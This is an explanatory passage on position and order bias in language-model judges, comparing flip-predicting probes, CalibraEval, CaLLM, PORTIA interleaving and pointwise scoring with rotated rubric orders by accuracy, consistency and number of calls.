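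A judge's choice partly predicts whether its verdict will flip. With X first, Judge P from the worked example picks the first slot on 75 questions, and 35 of those verdicts would flip. It picks the second slot on 25, and only 5 of those would flip. A probe that detected only the choice would therefore beat guessing. When the researchers compared only pairs on which the judge had made the same choice, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.850 to 0.785, still well above the baseline's 0.660.

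The study didn't test how many calls a probe would save. These rough estimates assume that the probe's scores for flipping and stable pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 80% of the flips on MT-bench, an evaluator using Qwen3-8B would have to repeat about 35% of pairs, and would miss flips on another 3.5%. To catch the same share with Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, the evaluator would have to repeat about 72% of pairs, hardly fewer than the 80% needed when choosing pairs at random. The first call should still place the answers at random, because any slot preference the judge has will still affect the flips the probe misses.

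Judging a pair in both orders also doesn't show which answer is better when the verdict flips. In the first order, the four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs with stable verdicts but only 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdicts flipped. A flipped verdict picks the opposite answer, so their accuracy on those pairs in the second order must have been 49% to 53%. Recording those pairs as ties would therefore lose little information.

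The probe requires access to the judge's internal activity, so it can't be used with models available only through an API. The results leave out 14% of the JudgeBench pool and 25% of the MT-bench comparisons, because the study kept only pairs for which all four judges gave usable verdicts in both orders.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

If a judge favoured the first slot equally strongly on every pair, an evaluator could estimate that preference from single calls in varied order and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* why this works for position but not for a bias such as favouring elaborate answers. An answer can change slots between comparisons without changing in quality, but it is equally elaborate in every one. Assuming that all elaborate answers are slightly better, and the judge's bias towards them correspondingly weaker,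 leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged, so more comparisons can't show how much of the judge's preference is bias.

Estimates of judges' preference for the first slot, in log-odds, include +1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Given two equally good answers, Qwen would pick the first about 75% of the time and Gemini about 21%. But a single number per judge can't represent a preference that changes from pair to pair.

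#### CalibraEval

CalibraEval, the method of Li and colleagues, corrects the probability that the judge assigns to the label "A" and needs no human labels. For each pair in a fitting set, the judge sees three prompts:

- *s*₀ is the probability of "A" when X is labelled "A" and comes first.
- *s*₁ is the probability of "A" when X keeps that label but comes second.
- *s*₂ is the probability of "A" when Y is labelled "A" and comes first.

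The method then looks for a correction *g* that makes this loss as small as possible over the fitting set:

loss = [*g*(*s*₀) + *g*(*s*₂) − 1]² + [*g*(*s*₀) − *g*(*s*₁)]² − λ[*g*(*s*₀) − *g*(*s*₂)]²

The first term is zero if X's corrected probability is the same whether X is labeled "A" or "B". The second is zero if that probability stays the same when X moves to the other slot and keeps its label. The third stops the method from setting every probability to 50%, which would make the first two terms zero without showing which answer is better. The correction must also preserve the order of the probabilities, so if one is higher than another before correction, it can't be lower afterward.

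Suppose a judge gives "A" a probability of 90% when X has that label and 60% when Y has it. It picks "A" both times, so its verdict changes from X to Y. Subtracting the shared preference for "A" in log-odds changes the probabilities to 71% and 29%, so X wins both times. This is the same as accepting "A" only when its original probability is above about 79%.

But the correction uses only the probability, so it applies the same threshold to every pair. If the judge gives "A" 40% in one order and 10% in the other on another pair, it picks "B" both times, and making that verdict consistent requires a threshold between 10% and 40%. No single threshold works for both pairs. CalibraEval can therefore help a judge like P, whose flips mostly favour one slot, much more than one like Q, whose flips favour the two slots about equally.

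Li and colleagues tested six judges on RewardBench, MT-bench and PreferenceBench. The table gives the average agreement between verdicts when slots and labels were swapped, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The middle column shows the effect of telling the judge to ignore order, length and labels.

| Judge | No correction | Instruction | CalibraEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
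| Llama 3 8B | 31.1 | 25.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.6 | 24.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 28.7 | 15.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.5 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7 | 35.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.5 |

The weaker judges gained most but remained inconsistent, and GPT-4o hardly changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 65.3% to 67.1%.

These results don't show that the correction reduces the number of calls, because the researchers fitted it on the whole test set, with three calls per pair. They also report that fitting it on 10% of the data gave GPT-3.5 more than 85% of the improvement. That would take about 1.2 calls per pair. The evaluator needs the probabilities of the verdict labels. Not every provider supplies them, and they can be misleading if the judge would normally reason before answering.

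#### CaLLM

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human preferences to correct several biases at once. The judge evaluates each pair once and gives its confidence that the first answer is better. A separate program receives this score and a compressed numerical representation of how the two answers differ. The program learns when the judge's scores are systematically too high or too low by training on pairs with known human preferences, then adjusts the scores of new pairs.

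The goal is multicalibration. A judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in 70% of the pairs that it scores at 70%, and likewise for other scores. Multicalibration requires this within many groups of pairs, such as those where the first answer is longer.

The method's guarantee covers groups whose error pattern can be recovered from the representation. The representation may miss part of the judge's error, part of what determines group membership, or both. The bound on the remaining bias multiplies these two gaps, so a large gap in one does little harm if the other is small.

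The bias can remain if the gaps in group membership and in the judge's error are both large. Suppose a judge scores every pair 50%, while people prefer the first answer 70% of the time in one half of the pairs and 30% in the other. The judge is calibrated overall but off by 20 points in each half, and the program can't correct this if the representation doesn't distinguish the halves. An evaluator who knows the groups can close the gap in group membership by supplying them directly. The product of the two gaps is then zero for those groups, even if the representation still misses part of the judge's error. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups and applies only to averages, not to individual pairs.

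The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge on five datasets. To measure position error, the researchers took the answer from whichever model came first alphabetically and grouped the pairs by whether that answer was in the first or second slot. The table shows the largest mismatch between the judge's scores and human preferences in either group. "Interleaved" is the method from *Split and Merge*, explained below.

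| Dataset (pairs) | Original score | Average of both orders | CalibraEval | Interleaved | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU (73,900) | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| ArenaExpl (53,800) | 16.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| PPE (10,200) | 15.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| RewardBench (3,000) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| MT-bench (709) | 15.9 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 12.5 |

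CaLLM appears to have a lower position error than both-order judging on four of the five datasets, but position error doesn't show how often verdicts flip. An average over both orders can't depend on which order came first, apart from random noise, yet it has a position error of 6 to 14. Much of that error must therefore come from other faults in the scores, such as overconfidence. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all scores more or less confident without using position, also beat both-order averaging on the three largest datasets (5.6 against 7.9 on PKU). The paper distinguishes its definition of bias from consistency after a swap.

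Accuracy improved too, from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench. Corrections that used the same human labels but took only the judge's scores as input reached 64% and 88%. CaLLM also uses information about the answers, so it may partly be learning which answers people prefer, independently of the judge.

CaLLM needs one call per pair but a lot of labelled data. On MT-bench, with about 570 labelled pairs for each fit, the reduction in position error was small compared with its uncertainty. The method also suits judges available only through an API, because position errors were nearly the same (2.7 on PKU and 4.2 on ArenaExpl) when it used a separate small embedding model instead of the judge's internals.

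### Changing the prompt

*Split and Merge*, from 2023, places matching parts of the two answers next to each other. Its method, PORTIA, works like this:

1. It divides each answer at sentence boundaries into three parts of similar length.
2. It interleaves them, so that the judge reads the first part of X, the first part of Y, the second part of X, and so on.
3. It has the judge assess this version and another in which Y's part comes first each time, and accepts the verdict if the two agree.
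4. If they disagree, it looks for the division that gives matching parts the most words in common, and repeats both calls.

PORTIA needs two to four calls per pair, no fewer than judging the pair in both orders. Its reported cost savings come from replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. With PORTIA, GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-4 on about 89% of the comparisons where GPT-4 was consistent, at less than a tenth of GPT-4's cost.

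On MT-bench, GPT-4's consistency rose from 92.8% to 98.0% when it scored both answers, and Claude 2's rose from 28.3% to 83.3% when it named the better one. Some of these gains could come from the second attempt itself. A judge that picked at random between the two answers on every call would agree with itself 50% of the time after one attempt and 75% after two. But a second random attempt wouldn't explain why agreement with people also rose on a sample of 80 questions, from 55% to 64% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 65% for GPT-4.

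PORTIA did little to reduce a strong preference for one position. An early Qwen model that gave one rating for the pair was consistent 8.1% of the time without PORTIA and 9.4% with it, and chose the second answer on over 90% of examples in both cases. Coding questions made up the largest share of PORTIA's failures (17%), perhaps because code is harder to divide. Interleaving also keeps the judge from reading either answer straight through, which could matter when judging the structure of an essay or the flow of a story.

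Telling the judge to ignore order adds almost no computation, but the evidence that this works is poor, and an evaluator shouldn't count on it to replace a swap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it, alongside judging each pair in both orders. In the tests by Li and colleagues, such an instruction lowered average consistency for five of the six judges. In *Split and Merge*, the prompt with which Claude 2 scored both answers included one, yet its verdicts were consistent only 47% of the time.

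### Scoring answers one at a time

Pointwise judging scores each answer separately, so the order of the candidates can't affect the result. In *J1*, the trained pointwise judge gave two answers the same score less often than its pairwise counterpart changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. But a pointwise prompt usually contains a rubric with a list of possible scores. Choosing from that list resembles answering a multiple-choice question, so the order of the scores may affect the judge's choice.

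*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open judges on four datasets. A judge unaffected by the order of the scores would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score more often, at 28%, than the last, at 17%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time.

The researchers then compared three ways of ordering the scores across ten calls for each answer. The fixed method always listed the scores from 1 to 5, and the random method shuffled them each time. The balanced method used rotations of the list, forwards and backwards, so every score appeared in every position twice.

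Averaging over balanced orders brought the judges' scores closer to human ratings than the fixed order did in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The correlation rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in those cases, mostly for judges with a strong bias, and the other four showed no detectable difference. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Random orders gave nearly the same improvement at each number, so three of them would usually be enough. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave only 8%, because the judge returned almost the same score each time.

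Although the correlation changed little, the fixed and balanced methods disagreed about the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties may account for some of these disagreements, because a judge that returns whole numbers from one fixed order will often give two answers the same score, whereas averaging over ten orders separates them.

Changes to the prompt didn't remove this bias either. The researchers measured how much the position of a score affected its chance of being chosen:

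| Change to the prompt | Remaining bias |
| --- | --- |
| Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options | 99% |
| Having the judge check its score after a first attempt | 94% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92% |
| Two worked examples, one at each end of the scale | 66% |
| Describing the scores in prose instead of a list | 121% |

The number of score options also affects the bias. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options. Gemma-3-27B's bias was about twice as strong with nine options as with five.

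A separate order effect appears when one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance. The position of a criterion affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. To correct this, the evaluator has to shuffle the criteria or ask about each one separately, because shuffling the score options isn't enough.

Pointwise scores can also vary with the scale used, a problem unrelated to order. *Split and Merge* had GPT-3.5 score 80 answers on scales that ended at 1, 10 and 100. If the scores were stable, a 0.7 on the first scale would become 7 and 70 on the others, but this didn't happen consistently for any of the 80 answers. Evaluators therefore need to use the same scale throughout.

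### Compared with judging both orders

Both-order judging needs no labels or special access, and it shows which verdicts flipped. The alternatives differ in what they need and in which errors they leave:

| Method | Judge calls | Also needs | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both orders | 2 per pair | Nothing | No clear winner on pairs that flip |
| Predicting flips | 1 per pair, plus 1 for each predicted flip | Internal activity, and training pairs with verdicts in both orders | Flips that the probe misses |
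| CalibraEval | 1 per pair, plus 2 for each fitting pair | Probabilities of the verdict labels | Flips that go against the judge's main preference |
| CaLLM | 1 per pair | Many human labels and an embedding model | An unknown number of flips |
| *Split and Merge* | 2 to 4 per pair | Answers long enough to divide | Pairs that still flip after two attempts |
| Pointwise, three rubric orders | 3 per answer | Nothing | Ties, and effects of the order of criteria |

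Whether pointwise judging saves calls depends on the number of systems. For two answers, judging the pair in both orders takes two calls, while scoring each answer separately under three rubric orders takes six. If every system is compared with every other, both methods take 12 calls per question for four systems. For ten systems, both-order judging takes 90 calls per question and pointwise judging takes 30.

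With full access to the model, an evaluator could instead use PINE, which changes the attention computation so that order can't affect the verdict.

For an overall win rate, one call per pair in random order is usually enough. Predicting flips or correcting scores is more useful when each verdict matters, for example as a training label. The evidence is weakest for this use, because none of these studies shows that a method with about one call per pair produces verdicts as stable as those from judging both orders. Before relying on such a method, an evaluator should run a random sample of pairs in both orders and count how many corrected verdicts still flip.
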